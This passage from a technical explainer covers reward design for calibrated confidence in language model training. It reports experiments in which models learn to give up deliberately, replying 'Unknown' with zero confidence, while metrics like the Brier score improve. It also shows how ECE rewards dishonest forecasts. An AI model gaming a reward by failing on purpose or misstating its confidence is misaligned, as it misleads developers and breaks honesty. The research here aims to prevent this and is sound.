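Damani and colleagues had shown mathematically that adding the log score to the reward could let a model earn more by answering wrongly, but they hadn't observed a model doing this on a realistic dataset. Tan and colleagues did observe it. In addition to using the safe reward rules described in the previous section, they trained the same small models on four rewards that can favor wrong answers: the Brier score alone, the log score alone, correctness minus twice the Brier score, and correctness plus the log score.

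Reinforcement learning with either score alone reduced the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters) from 16–44% to less than 0.1% on all four datasets.

The mixed rewards had subtler effects. The next table shows percent accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified, split by whether the model received both documents it needed.

| Model and reward | Both present | One missing | Both missing |
|---|---|---|---|
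| Qwen 2.5, correctness only | 63 | 43 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5, RLCR | 63 | 42 | 20 |
| Qwen 2.5, correctness minus twice Brier | 53 | 23 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5, correctness plus log | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 3, correctness only | 67 | 43 | 21 |
| Qwen 3, RLCR | 66 | 40 | 19 |
| Qwen 3, correctness minus twice Brier | 65 | 32 | 14 |
| Qwen 3, correctness plus log | 63 | 26 | 11 |

The models lost the largest share of their right answers on the hardest questions, as one would expect if they gave up where their chances were poor. With the doubled Brier term, Qwen 2.5 lost about a sixth of its right answers when both documents were present and more than half when both were missing. Both models lost more with the log version, which rewards deliberate failure whenever a model believes its chance of being right is below 65%, instead of 50%.

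A developer could easily mistake this behavior for training that had little effect. Qwen 2.5 answered 28% of all HotpotQA-Modified questions correctly before reinforcement learning and 29% after training with the doubled Brier term, but its accuracy rose from 44% to 53% with both documents present and fell from 12% to 10% with both missing. Only a comparison with the correctness-only run, which reached 42% overall, shows how much the model had failed to learn.

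By the end of training, Qwen 2.5 sometimes replied "Unknown" with confidence 0. It had been told to maximize its score and that higher confidence helps when the answer is right and hurts when it is wrong, but it hadn't been given the formula. So it couldn't have worked out from its instructions that giving up scores better on average when its chance of being right is below 50% under one reward and below 65% under another. The training updates are the more likely explanation for these replies.

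The incentive did not always change behavior. On DeepMath, both mixed rewards drove Qwen 2.5's accuracy to roughly zero, while it reached 42% when trained on correctness alone. But on ordinary HotpotQA, neither reward lowered accuracy by more than about a point. On BigMath, the doubled Brier term did no visible harm, and the log version lowered accuracy from 67% to 63%. Qwen 3 still answered 79% of DeepMath questions correctly after training with correctness plus the log score.

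Tan and colleagues do not establish when the hacking occurs, but judging by their figures, the model's initial accuracy seems to matter. Qwen 2.5 began with only 16% accuracy on DeepMath, and 18% on the easiest third of the problems, so until it learned more, answering "Unknown" scored better than an honest attempt on nearly every question. On BigMath it began at 45% on the easiest third, which gave it more correct answers to learn from.

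A model's ability to recognize hard questions probably matters too. A missing document is easy to notice, but ordinary HotpotQA includes every document. After training with the log version, Qwen 2.5's confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones there (AUROC 0.64). Its confidence averaged 72%, above the level at which giving up earns a better score, so few questions seemed worth abandoning.

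### Good confidence scores from a failing model

The usual measures of confidence make the failing models look excellent. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 on HotpotQA-Modified:

| Reward in training | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy minus Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 42% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 | −0.13 |
| RLCR | 42% | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
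| Correctness minus twice Brier | 29% | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| Correctness plus log | 10% | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Log alone | 0% | 0.0001 | 0.005 | none | 0.00 |

From RLCR downward, the Brier score and calibration error improve as accuracy falls. AUROC also improves, until there are too few right answers to compute it. A developer who selected the version with the best Brier score would choose the one that answers nothing. This can happen even if the model wasn't trained on a bad reward, because selecting among saved versions creates the same pressure.

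Gneiting and Raftery's warning about comparing forecasters applies here. Two models that take the same test but write their own answers are forecasting different events, so their Brier scores aren't comparable. The last column, the average RLCR reward, avoids this problem by also counting accuracy. RLCR ranks first in that column, which also shows the collapse of the others.

### Which rewards are safe

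Tan and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards are safe. Write f(c) for the reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) for the reward for a wrong one. They call a scheme non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

- Interpretability: f rises with c and g falls with c, so confidence helps when the answer is right and hurts when it is wrong.
- Proper scoring: for any belief p, stating c = p gives the best expected reward.
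- Best effort: the expected reward for an honest report, p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p), rises with p.

The interpretability condition is redundant, since every proper scheme satisfies it. Best effort is the new requirement, and we can check it by seeing how the expected reward changes when an honest model's chance of being right, p, rises slightly. The model earns f a little more often and g a little less often, and it also states a slightly higher confidence. The change in stated confidence has no first-order effect on the expected reward, because the honest confidence was already the best one. The honest expected reward therefore rises at the rate f(p) − g(p), which is how much more a right answer earns than a wrong one at that confidence.

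This gap can only grow as confidence rises, so it is smallest at zero. That gives the main theorem, in words: a proper scheme is non-hackable exactly when a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at confidence near zero. (Strictly, this is a weak version that allows ties. Grading only right or wrong passes it, because failure never pays, although the model has no reason to state its true confidence.)

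Under the Brier score alone, a right answer with confidence 0 scores −1 and a wrong one scores 0. RLCR adds one point for correctness, which brings both scores to 0. This gives the Brier term the largest weight it can have, relative to correctness, without letting a wrong answer outscore a right one. If the Brier term were doubled, the right answer would score 1 − 2 = −1, while the wrong one would still score 0.

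The log score is worse because the reward for a right answer approaches minus infinity as the stated confidence approaches zero, and no fixed bonus can make up for that. Damani and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to bounded proper rules, for which a large enough bonus always exists.

The log score can still be used because, in practice, a model can't state a confidence arbitrarily close to zero. In the experiments, the lowest possible confidence counted as 1/202. Tan and colleagues multiplied the log score by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, which makes best effort hold at every confidence above 1/203, just below the lowest value available. With this reward, Qwen 2.5 reached 43% accuracy on DeepMath. With the log score at full weight and the same limits on confidence, it had reached 0%. Only the weight of the log score relative to correctness differed, so that weight caused the collapse.

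### Building safe rewards from abstention thresholds

Averaging the abstention tests in the previous section over many thresholds also guarantees that a model can't raise its expected reward by answering wrongly on purpose. At each threshold t, a model that answers only when its belief p that it is correct exceeds t expects a reward of (p − t)/(1 − t) if it answers and 0 if it abstains. This expected reward is never negative and never falls as p rises, so the same is true of the average.

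Tan and colleagues also prove the converse, that every non-hackable scheme is a weighted average of such tests, plus a fixed reward for right answers and a fixed reward for wrong ones. The fixed reward for right answers must be at least as large as the one for wrong answers. A designer can therefore choose how much weight to give each threshold and be sure that the resulting reward is non-hackable.

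Part of this mathematics dates from 1966, when Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and Edward Massengill published *Admissible probability measurement procedures* in *Psychometrika*. According to Tan and colleagues, the paper contains almost the same formula for proper rules, but without the best-effort condition. It also covers a respondent who lists several possible answers, gives a probability for each, and earns a fixed bonus if the right answer is on the list. The newer work deals with a single answer and allows the bonus to depend on the stated confidence. The 1966 paper also has a "truncated logarithmic scoring system", which resembles the limits on confidence that make the log score usable here.

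The safe schemes mostly preserved accuracy in training. Tan and colleagues tested seven that reward both correctness and calibration. On BigMath and both versions of HotpotQA, Qwen 2.5 trained with any of the seven scored within two percentage points of its accuracy when trained with a reward for correctness alone.

The exception is the Brier-log Hybrid's loss of accuracy on DeepMath, mentioned in the previous section, which doesn't look like confidence reward hacking. When the problems are divided into thirds by difficulty, the model lost between 30% and 43% of its right answers in each third, with the smallest share lost in the hardest. Its AUROC was only 0.63, whereas models that gave up on hard questions with confidence 0 had very high values. A safe reward removes the incentive to answer wrongly, but accuracy can still fall during training for other reasons.

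### When an honest guess earns almost nothing

A non-hackable reward guarantees that an honest attempt earns at least as much as a deliberate failure, but the difference may be too small to learn from. Under RLCR, if a model has a 5% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.05² = 0.0025 for an honest attempt and 0 for answering "Unknown".

Even that small advantage depends on stating the confidence accurately. The expected RLCR reward is c(2p − c), which is negative when the stated confidence c is more than twice the belief p. A model that states 15% confidence in a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.0075, so it would do better to say "Unknown". Language models are often much more overconfident than that at the start of training.

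Low chances of success are normal in open-ended forecasting. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles, such as which country would host the COP30 climate summit in November 2025. The model gets no list of options. It gives one answer and its estimate of the probability that the answer is right, and another language model checks the answer against the real outcome.

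The researchers compared three rewards on 207 validation questions. (What they call the Brier score is the whole RLCR reward, including the point for correctness.)

- With accuracy alone as the reward, the model's average RLCR score was negative, worse than it would have got by stating a confidence of 0 every time.
- With the RLCR reward, the score improved, and accuracy rose somewhat. But the model answered "Unknown" with confidence near 0 in about 40% of its replies.
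- With the RLCR reward plus a second point for correctness, it answered "Unknown" in only about 4% of replies. Accuracy was higher than with RLCR alone and the RLCR score was about the same.

The researchers attribute this to RLCR giving right and wrong answers almost the same reward when confidence is low, which discourages exploration. A model that always says "Unknown" never learns which of its guesses would have been right. With the second point, an honest guess at 5% earns 0.0525 on average, 21 times as much as before, and still earns 0.0425 if the model overstates its confidence as 15%. The replies look the same as in confidence reward hacking, but this isn't quite that, since under RLCR an honest attempt always had a slightly higher expected reward than giving up.

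The researchers asked the model at several stages of training which country would face a new 25% US tariff by 30 July 2025. The correct answer was India. Before training, the model said South Korea with 85% confidence and scored −0.72. Late in training, it still answered wrongly, but with 30% confidence, and scored −0.09. Answering "Unknown" would have scored 0. Over many questions, however, guesses made with 30% confidence earn 0.09 each on average if 30% of them are right.

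The second point for a correct answer halves the weight of calibration relative to correctness, but the RLCR score didn't fall in this comparison. Damani and colleagues saw little need for such a change on HotpotQA, where their model got more than 60% of its answers right and an honest attempt usually earned a good reward. For yes-or-no questions, the OpenForecaster project used the plain Brier score with no reward for correctness. This is safe because the question fixes the event and the model supplies only a probability.

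### When "I don't know" is the right answer

When both relevant documents are missing in HotpotQA-Modified, a user might well prefer "the sources don't say" to a guess, although "Unknown" has counted as a failure so far. The grader compares that reply with the original answer and marks it wrong, so it scores no higher than an irrelevant answer like "banana". Tan and colleagues list this as a limitation and ask whether a model should say "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or speculate with confidence near 0% and point out what is missing.

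For the first option, the grader would have to accept "not enough information" as the right answer to some questions, and someone would have to decide which ones. That isn't easy even in HotpotQA-Modified, where the researchers know which documents they removed. After training for correctness, Qwen 2.5 still gave the right answer to 21% of the questions with both documents missing, presumably from memory or by lucky guesses. Whether a question is answerable therefore depends partly on the model. If the grader took into account which facts each model had learned, a model that had learned fewer would get credit for "not enough information" more often.

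With the second option, the model always guesses, and software decides afterwards what to show the user. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* suggests replacing any answer whose probability is below 10% with "I do not know". The cutoff can differ between a medical tool and a brainstorming tool without retraining the model. But this rule works well only if the model's low confidences are accurate, and those are the ones that RLCR encourages least on hard questions.

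A designer can also build the preference for abstaining into the reward. Tan and colleagues start with a non-hackable scheme, in which a right answer given with confidence q earns f(q) and a wrong one earns g(q). They choose a confidence τ, then subtract f(τ) from the reward for right answers and g(τ) from the reward for wrong ones. Honest confidence remains optimal, but a better chance of being right now raises the expected reward only above τ. Applied to RLCR, this change gives an honest attempt with probability p of being right an expected reward of (p − τ)².

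They describe τ as the confidence below which it is better to abstain. But the threshold is higher if abstaining means replying "Unknown" with confidence 0 and being graded as wrong. That reply earns τ², and (p − τ)² exceeds τ² only when p is more than 2τ. To make a model abstain below 40%, a designer therefore needs to set τ to 0.2. Setting it to 0.4 would make abstaining the better choice up to a belief of 80%.

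The DeepMath results also suggest waiting to introduce the cutoff until the model is reasonably accurate. A model that starts training with poor accuracy may fall below the cutoff on almost every question and learn to say "Unknown" before it has learned to answer. Waiting should reduce that risk, though Tan and colleagues did not test this.

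## How the training algorithm can change the probability that is rewarded

The training algorithm turns rewards into changes to the model, and these changes may favor a report other than the one with the highest expected reward. For example, the standard form of GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt, can train a model whose belief is 70% to report 99%, even when the reward is strictly proper.

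### One question, four reports

Standard GRPO treats a forecasting question as follows:

1. The model writes several replies to the question, each ending in a probability.
2. The reward function scores every report against the outcome.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. This gives each reply's advantage.
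5. The update makes replies with positive advantages more probable and replies with negative advantages less probable, in proportion to the advantage.

Suppose the belief is 70%, the reward is the negative Brier score, and the four reports are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The last two columns are averages over the outcomes, weighted 0.7 and 0.3.

| Report | Score minus mean, event happens | Score minus mean, event doesn't happen | Expected advantage without step 4 | Expected advantage with step 4 |
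|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | 0.215 | 0.005 | −0.66 |
| 70% | −0.015 | 0.085 | 0.015 | −0.03 |
| 80% | 0.035 | −0.065 | 0.005 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | 0.38 |

Without the division, the honest report has the highest expected advantage. With it, the 90% report does, and training slightly discourages the honest one.

Subtracting the mean is harmless because all four reports are scored against the same outcome, so it shifts every score by the same amount and preserves the differences between them. Ye and colleagues prove that, with G reports in a group, the expected update is exactly 1 − 1/G times what it would be without the subtraction. With four reports, the expected update is a quarter smaller but points in the same direction. The subtraction also makes the updates less noisy.

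The division is different because the divisor, the standard deviation of the four scores, depends on the outcome. It is 0.057 if the event happens and 0.168 if it doesn't, so dividing makes the second set of advantages about three times smaller relative to the first. An overconfident report usually gains a little and occasionally loses a lot, and the division cuts the large loss down to the size of the usual gain.

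### The tilted target

Ye and colleagues worked out which probability the standardized update favors. Let q(k) be the belief in outcome k, and let σ(k) be the standard deviation of the scores that the model's current reports would get if k happened. The update points toward the report

q(k)/σ(k), divided by the sum of q(j)/σ(j) over all outcomes j.

(In practice the algorithm adds a tiny constant to each σ to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose the belief is 70% and the scores spread twice as widely if the event doesn't happen. Dividing each probability by its relative spread gives 0.7/1 = 0.7 and 0.3/2 = 0.15, so the target is 0.7/0.85, or about 82%. In the four-report example, where the ratio of the spreads was nearly 3, the target is 87%. The target equals the belief only if the spread is the same under every outcome.

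Whether a scoring rule is proper depends on the size of its scores under one outcome relative to another, and dividing by the standard deviation removes this information. If a designer multiplied every score for "event doesn't happen" by ten, the best report would change, but the standard deviation of those scores would also grow tenfold, so the advantages would stay the same.

The formula holds for very large groups whose replies all rest on the same evidence, and it gives the direction of a single update. Ye and colleagues trained with groups of 16. Each reply drew on a separate news search, so the spread of scores also reflected differences in the search results.

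The division doesn't cause this problem in the mathematics training for which GRPO became popular. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that, when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, standard GRPO maximizes a rescaled version of the probability of answering correctly, which rises whenever that probability does. The division can therefore change how much weight each question gets but not which answer is best. Each math question has one fixed answer, whereas a forecaster with a belief of 70% must learn from a mixture of events that happened and events that didn't.

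A model that states confidence in its own answers falls between these cases. Right and wrong answers in the same group share a divisor. But if the model gives the same answer every time, the group's answers are all right or all wrong, so the divisor again depends on the outcome.

### The feedback loop toward 0 and 1

The target depends on the model's current reports, so it moves as they move. Suppose the reports cluster tightly around r. Under the Brier score, raising a report slightly changes the score at a rate of 2(1 − r) if the event happens and −2r if it doesn't. The spread is therefore r/(1 − r) times as large when the event doesn't happen. In terms of odds (a probability divided by one minus itself), this means

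target odds = belief odds × report odds.

If a model honestly reports a belief of 70%, the odds are 2.33 for both its belief and its report, so the target odds are their product, 5.44, or 84%. When its reports reach 84%, the target is 93%, and when they reach 93%, the target is 97%. The target is higher than the current report whenever the belief is above 50%, and lower whenever it is below 50%.

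Every smooth proper rule, including the log and spherical scores, gives the same ratio of spreads. After the division, a report's expected advantage is proportional to (2p − 1) times its distance above r, where p is the belief. The naive linear rule from the first section has the same slope, 2p − 1, and under it the best report is always 0 or 1. Standard GRPO therefore in effect replaces any of these rules with the naive one when reports cluster tightly.

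Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this loop in simulations with a true probability of 70% and the log score as the reward. While the reports were spread evenly from 1% to 99%, the advantages were close to correct, because the scores had the same spread under both outcomes. Once the reports concentrated around 70%, the division inflated the advantages of higher reports, and it inflated them further once the reports were near 100%. They found a similar pattern with the Brier score and conjectured that strictly proper rules in general behave this way. The slope calculation supports the conjecture for tightly clustered reports.

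### Why the target can also be too flat

Standardization can also make the target less extreme than the belief. If the belief is 70% but the reports cluster around 30%, the target is 50%. With two outcomes this is temporary, because the reports rise past 50%, and the target then becomes more extreme than the belief.

With more outcomes, the distortion can be different. Suppose a model starts out giving each of three outcomes about a third, and its reports differ only in how much they give the first outcome, with the rest split equally. The scores are then twice as spread out if the first outcome happens as if either of the others does. If the model believes the probabilities are 60%, 20% and 20%, the target is 43%, 29% and 29%, which is too flat. If it believes they are 40%, 30% and 30%, the target is 25%, 37.5% and 37.5%, so training lowers the first outcome's probability from 33% when it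 should raise it to 40%.

Ye and colleagues prove that the target is at least as sharp as the belief whenever more likely outcomes have smaller spreads. Without that ordering, the target may be sharper or flatter, or shift probability from one outcome to another.

### Overconfident models with normal accuracy

Bereket and Leskovec compared standard GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation, with three methods that don't. The first was GRPO without this division. The second, RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), subtracts the mean score of the other replies in the group. The third, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), subtracts an estimate of the expected reward, which a second model is trained to produce. All four used the log score as the reward.

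Their first test used synthetic data with known probabilities. They made 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, gave each category a random probability of "yes", and drew each answer using its category's probability. The forecaster was a minimal model that only had to learn which of 99 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, to report for each category. With standard GRPO, it learned to report 1% for categories with a true probability below one half and 99% for those above.

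The second test used a real language model, Qwen3-4B, and laboratory results. In the original experiments, biologists used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to reduce the activity of about 2,000 genes one at a time and measured the effects on cells. The model had to give the probability that suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. The researchers balanced the data so that half the answers were "yes", and tested the model on genes whose suppression it hadn't seen in training.

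| Method | Calibration error, synthetic | Accuracy, synthetic | Calibration error, CRISPR | AUROC, CRISPR | Accuracy, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Standard GRPO's calibration error on the CRISPR test was more than seven times that of any other method, but its accuracy was within a percentage point of theirs. Accuracy here depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, so a developer who tracks only accuracy won't notice the miscalibration. AUROC fell slightly, because once most forecasts are near 1% or 99%, they no longer distinguish a 60% event from a 90% one.

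The comparison does show standard GRPO late in its decline. Its reward on validation data began to drop early, and the researchers kept training to see where its reported probabilities would settle. A developer who saved the version with the best validation reward would get a less overconfident model than the one shown.

### The same fault in a larger forecaster

Ye and colleagues tested the effect of dividing by the standard deviation on GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model that searches for news and often has to choose among several outcomes. They trained it twice with the Brier score as the reward and twice with the log score. The two runs for each score differed only in whether the algorithm did the division. The table shows test scores over 3,188 forecasts. Lower is better for the Brier score, which ranges from 0 to 2 here, and higher is better for the log score.

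| Reward in training | Brier score, with division | Brier score, without | Log score, with division | Log score, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | −2.005 | −1.515 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 | −2.127 | −1.542 |

The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.731 in the main evaluation, and both standardized runs scored worse. However, about half of the gap between the two Brier-reward runs comes from invalid forecasts, each of which got the worst possible score. The standardized run produced 121 of them, and the run without the division produced 3. The two log-reward runs had almost equal numbers of invalid forecasts (10 and 13), so the gap between them reflects the probabilities themselves. The floor on the log score can't explain that gap either, since both runs used it.

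On questions where both runs gave valid forecasts, removing the division still significantly improved the Brier and log scores. Accuracy didn't differ significantly in either pair. Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score showed that the division mainly harmed reliability and affected resolution much less. The standardized models still separated likely outcomes from unlikely ones about as well, but their probabilities were too extreme. The theory also allowed for flattening on these questions, but exaggeration was the stronger effect.

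### Training forecasters without the division

Forecasting researchers had dropped the division before this theory was complete. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The reward was the negative Brier score, and the model saw each question once, in date order. After standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during a press event with Emmanuel Macron, the model described the chance as "almost zero" and reported 0.000.

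Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme. Some events are nearly certain and warrant extreme forecasts, but the two runs differed only in the division.

Removing the standardization also caused problems. Some replies switched between English and Chinese or broke down into fragments, and Turtel and colleagues warn that unstandardized updates are more sensitive to outliers. For a longer training run with 100,000 additional machine-generated questions, they added penalties for gibberish, non-English text and missing explanations. Such penalties leave the honest report optimal as long as they don't depend on the stated probability. In that run, gibberish became less common, and 13.1% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability range.

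They also tried ReMax, a method that subtracts a learned estimate of the reward and doesn't divide. These are the results on 1,265 later questions:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Both methods improved accuracy and calibration, though neither matched the market.

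### Five proper rewards, five different models

Even if updates point in the right direction, a limited training run may end before the model reaches the honest report. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS on 7,076 news questions with five strictly proper rewards. They subtracted the group mean but left out the division. They also left out the KL penalty, a common term that penalizes a model for drifting from its starting version, because it adds a second objective besides the score.

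Two of the rewards came from the Beta family, which lets a designer choose where on the probability scale errors matter most. Beta(2,8) puts the most weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on probabilities near 50%.

| Reward in training | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
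| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Beta(8,8) barely improved calibration. A model still gets its highest expected score by reporting its true belief, but if it believes 90% and reports 99%, it loses less than a millionth of a point on average, compared with 0.008 under the Brier score. Training therefore gets almost no signal at that end of the scale. The other four rewards differed too little to rank, since the main comparison used one training run per reward. When the researchers repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds, small differences in overall performance varied with the seed.

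### When replies affect each other's rewards

Subtracting the mean is safe only if each reply's reward does not depend on the other replies in the group. The Brier or log score of a stated probability meets this condition because it depends only on that reply and the outcome. But a model can also express probabilities through how often it gives each answer, and a reward for matching a target distribution then has to compare replies. Gao, Shi and colleagues prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) that subtracting the mean changes the objective in such cases. The changed objective rewards a reply for lowering the scores of the others.

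Suppose 70% of people would answer "yes" to a survey question and 30% "no", and a model should answer in the same proportions. Each reply's reward is twice the target share of its answer, minus the fraction of the other replies in its group that match it. With two replies per group, if one is "yes" and the other "no", their rewards are 1.4 and 0.6, so the update makes "yes" more likely. Two identical replies get the same reward and cause no update. The model therefore ends up always answering "yes". With eight replies per group, it settles at 97% "yes", and even with an unlimited number it settles at 90%.

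Gao and colleagues tested this on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model with survey questions from many countries. With two replies per group, GRPO raised the squared error between the model's answer frequencies and the real ones from 0.20 to 0.49. Dividing by the standard deviation made little difference (0.51). Their alternative, Team-GRPO, reduced the error to 0.08. It credits each reply with its effect on the whole group's reward, which makes the target distribution optimal again.

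## Why calibration error can reward a dishonest forecast

Under the Brier score, a forecaster can't make up for a bad report by misreporting on another question, because each report is compared with its own outcome and the scores are added up. Calibration error instead compares stated probabilities with how often events happened. A single event has no frequency, so the measure needs a group of questions, and each report affects how the others count toward the error.

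The usual version is the expected calibration error (ECE), which the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes as the most common calibration measure in deep learning. To compute it, sort N reports into bins, often ten of equal width. If bin b holds n(b) reports that average c(b), and the event happened in a fraction f(b) of those cases, then

ECE = the sum over all bins of (n(b)/N) × |f(b) − c(b)|.

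Suppose a model states 70% confidence in ten answers, and six are right. It then gives an eleventh answer, which is right, and it is certain of it. If it says 100%, the first ten answers have a gap of 0.1 between confidence and accuracy and the eleventh has none, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 10/11 × 0.1 = 0.091. If it says 70%, all eleven answers fall in the same bin, seven of them are right, and ECE falls to |0.636 − 0.7| = 0.064. ECE falls because understating confidence in the last answer partly offsets the overconfidence in the first ten. Under the Brier score, the same misreport would add a loss of 0.09 on the eleventh answer and leave the losses on the first ten unchanged.

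### One probability for every question

The simplest way to get a low ECE is to give every question the same probability, like the first section's forecaster who said 30% every day. ECE multiplied by N is the sum, over bins, of the absolute difference between the total of the reports and the number of events. Reports that were too high cancel reports that were too low only if they are in the same bin. If a forecaster replaces every report with the average of all its reports, they all land in one bin and all the errors can cancel. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that this replacement never raises the error, whatever the outcomes, for ECE and the other calibration measures in use at the time.

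An honest forecaster has a positive ECE even with perfect knowledge of the probabilities, because of luck. Out of 100 events with a 50% chance, the number that happen typically differs from 50 by about four. More bins mean fewer reports in each, and so larger deviations. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, illustrate this with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. For 1,000 such questions, the approximate expected results are:

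| Forecaster | ECE, 10 bins | ECE, 100 bins | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the true probabilities | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.167 |
| Always reports 50% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.250 |

The forecaster who knows everything there is to know has three to ten times the ECE of the one who knows only the average. Adding questions shrinks both errors but doesn't close the relative gap between them. If every distinct probability gets its own bin, as in the theoretical definition of ECE, the honest forecaster's error doesn't shrink at all, because each bin holds a single event that either happened or didn't.

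### One hundred cardinals

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives an example in which the less informative forecast gets a perfect calibration score. One hundred cardinals meet to elect a pope, and two forecasters estimate each cardinal's chance of being elected. The first gives every cardinal 1%. The second gives five front-runners 10% each and the other 95 about 0.5% each. One of the front-runners wins.

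| Measure | 1% for everyone | Front-runners at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.0098 |
| Total Brier loss | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Total log score (higher is better) | −5.6 | −3.2 |

The forecast that gave every question 1% has one bin, with one success in 100 questions, so its ECE is zero. The other forecast gave five front-runners 10% each and 95 outsiders 0.5% each. One of the front-runners won, a rate of 20%, and none of the outsiders did, so its ECE is 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.005 = 0.0098. But this forecast has the lower total Brier loss. Its loss on the winner was 0.9² = 0.81, compared with 0.99² = 0.98 for the 1% forecast, and the other 99 questions added only 0.04 to its total.

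No result could have made the second forecaster look calibrated. Only one cardinal can win, so the success rate among the five front-runners had to be 0% or 20%, never the forecast 10%. If an outsider had won, the ECE would have been 0.010 and the Brier loss 1.04. If the front-runners really had a combined chance of one half, the second forecaster's expected Brier loss was about 0.95, which is better than the 0.99 from saying 1% every time. But the 1% forecaster could be sure of a perfect ECE before the cardinals voted.

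These numbers depend on where the bins begin and end. With ten equal bins, 10% lies on a boundary. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) puts boundary values in the lower bin, which would put all 100 of the second forecaster's reports in one bin. Their average is 0.975% and the success rate is 1%, so ECE would be 0.00025. Putting boundary values in the upper bin would make the ECE 39 times as large.

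### Repairing the record

A forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next report can also use later reports to offset calibration error caused by earlier bad luck. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, describe a forecaster who knows in advance that the first half of a sequence consists of fair coin tosses and the second half consists of events that are certain to happen.

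Suppose a forecaster must predict 500 fair coin tosses and 500 events that are certain to happen. An honest forecaster gives each toss a 50% chance of heads and each certain event a 100% chance. The number of heads will typically differ from 250 by about nine, which gives an ECE of about 0.009.

A strategic forecaster says 62.5% for every toss. After 500 tosses and 250 heads, its record at 62.5% is badly off, because 500 such reports should have come with 312.5 heads. The forecaster therefore keeps saying 62.5% about events that it knows will happen, and each one reduces the shortfall by 0.375. After 167 of these events, 417 of the 667 outcomes it gave 62.5% have happened, which is about 62.5%. It then says 100% for the remaining 333. Its ECE is now about 0.0001, although 667 of its 1,000 reports misstated its beliefs. The honest forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.125 compared with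 0.156.

The forecaster misreports the probability as 62.5% from the start because this makes a shortfall of heads almost inevitable. It can make up for a shortfall with events that are certain to happen, but those events can't correct for too many heads.

Most tests of language models don't allow this, because the model answers each question without learning how it did on the others. A forecasting system that runs for months and can see its own record could do it. Giving every question the same probability needs no feedback, so it works in both settings.

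### How much can a forecaster gain?

Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, began the systematic study of this problem. They assume that the forecaster knows the process generating the outcomes and sees each outcome before the next report. They want a calibration measure to have three properties, stated here for its total over T questions:

- Completeness: if the reports are accurate, the total grows more slowly than T, so the average error goes to zero.
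- Soundness: if the reports are systematically wrong, the total grows in proportion to T.
- Truthfulness: no strategy has a much lower expected total than honest reporting.

Proper scoring rules are sound and truthful but not complete, because they can penalize a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. Under the Brier score, for example, an honest forecaster of fair coin tosses loses 0.25 on every toss. This is why researchers want a separate measure of calibration.

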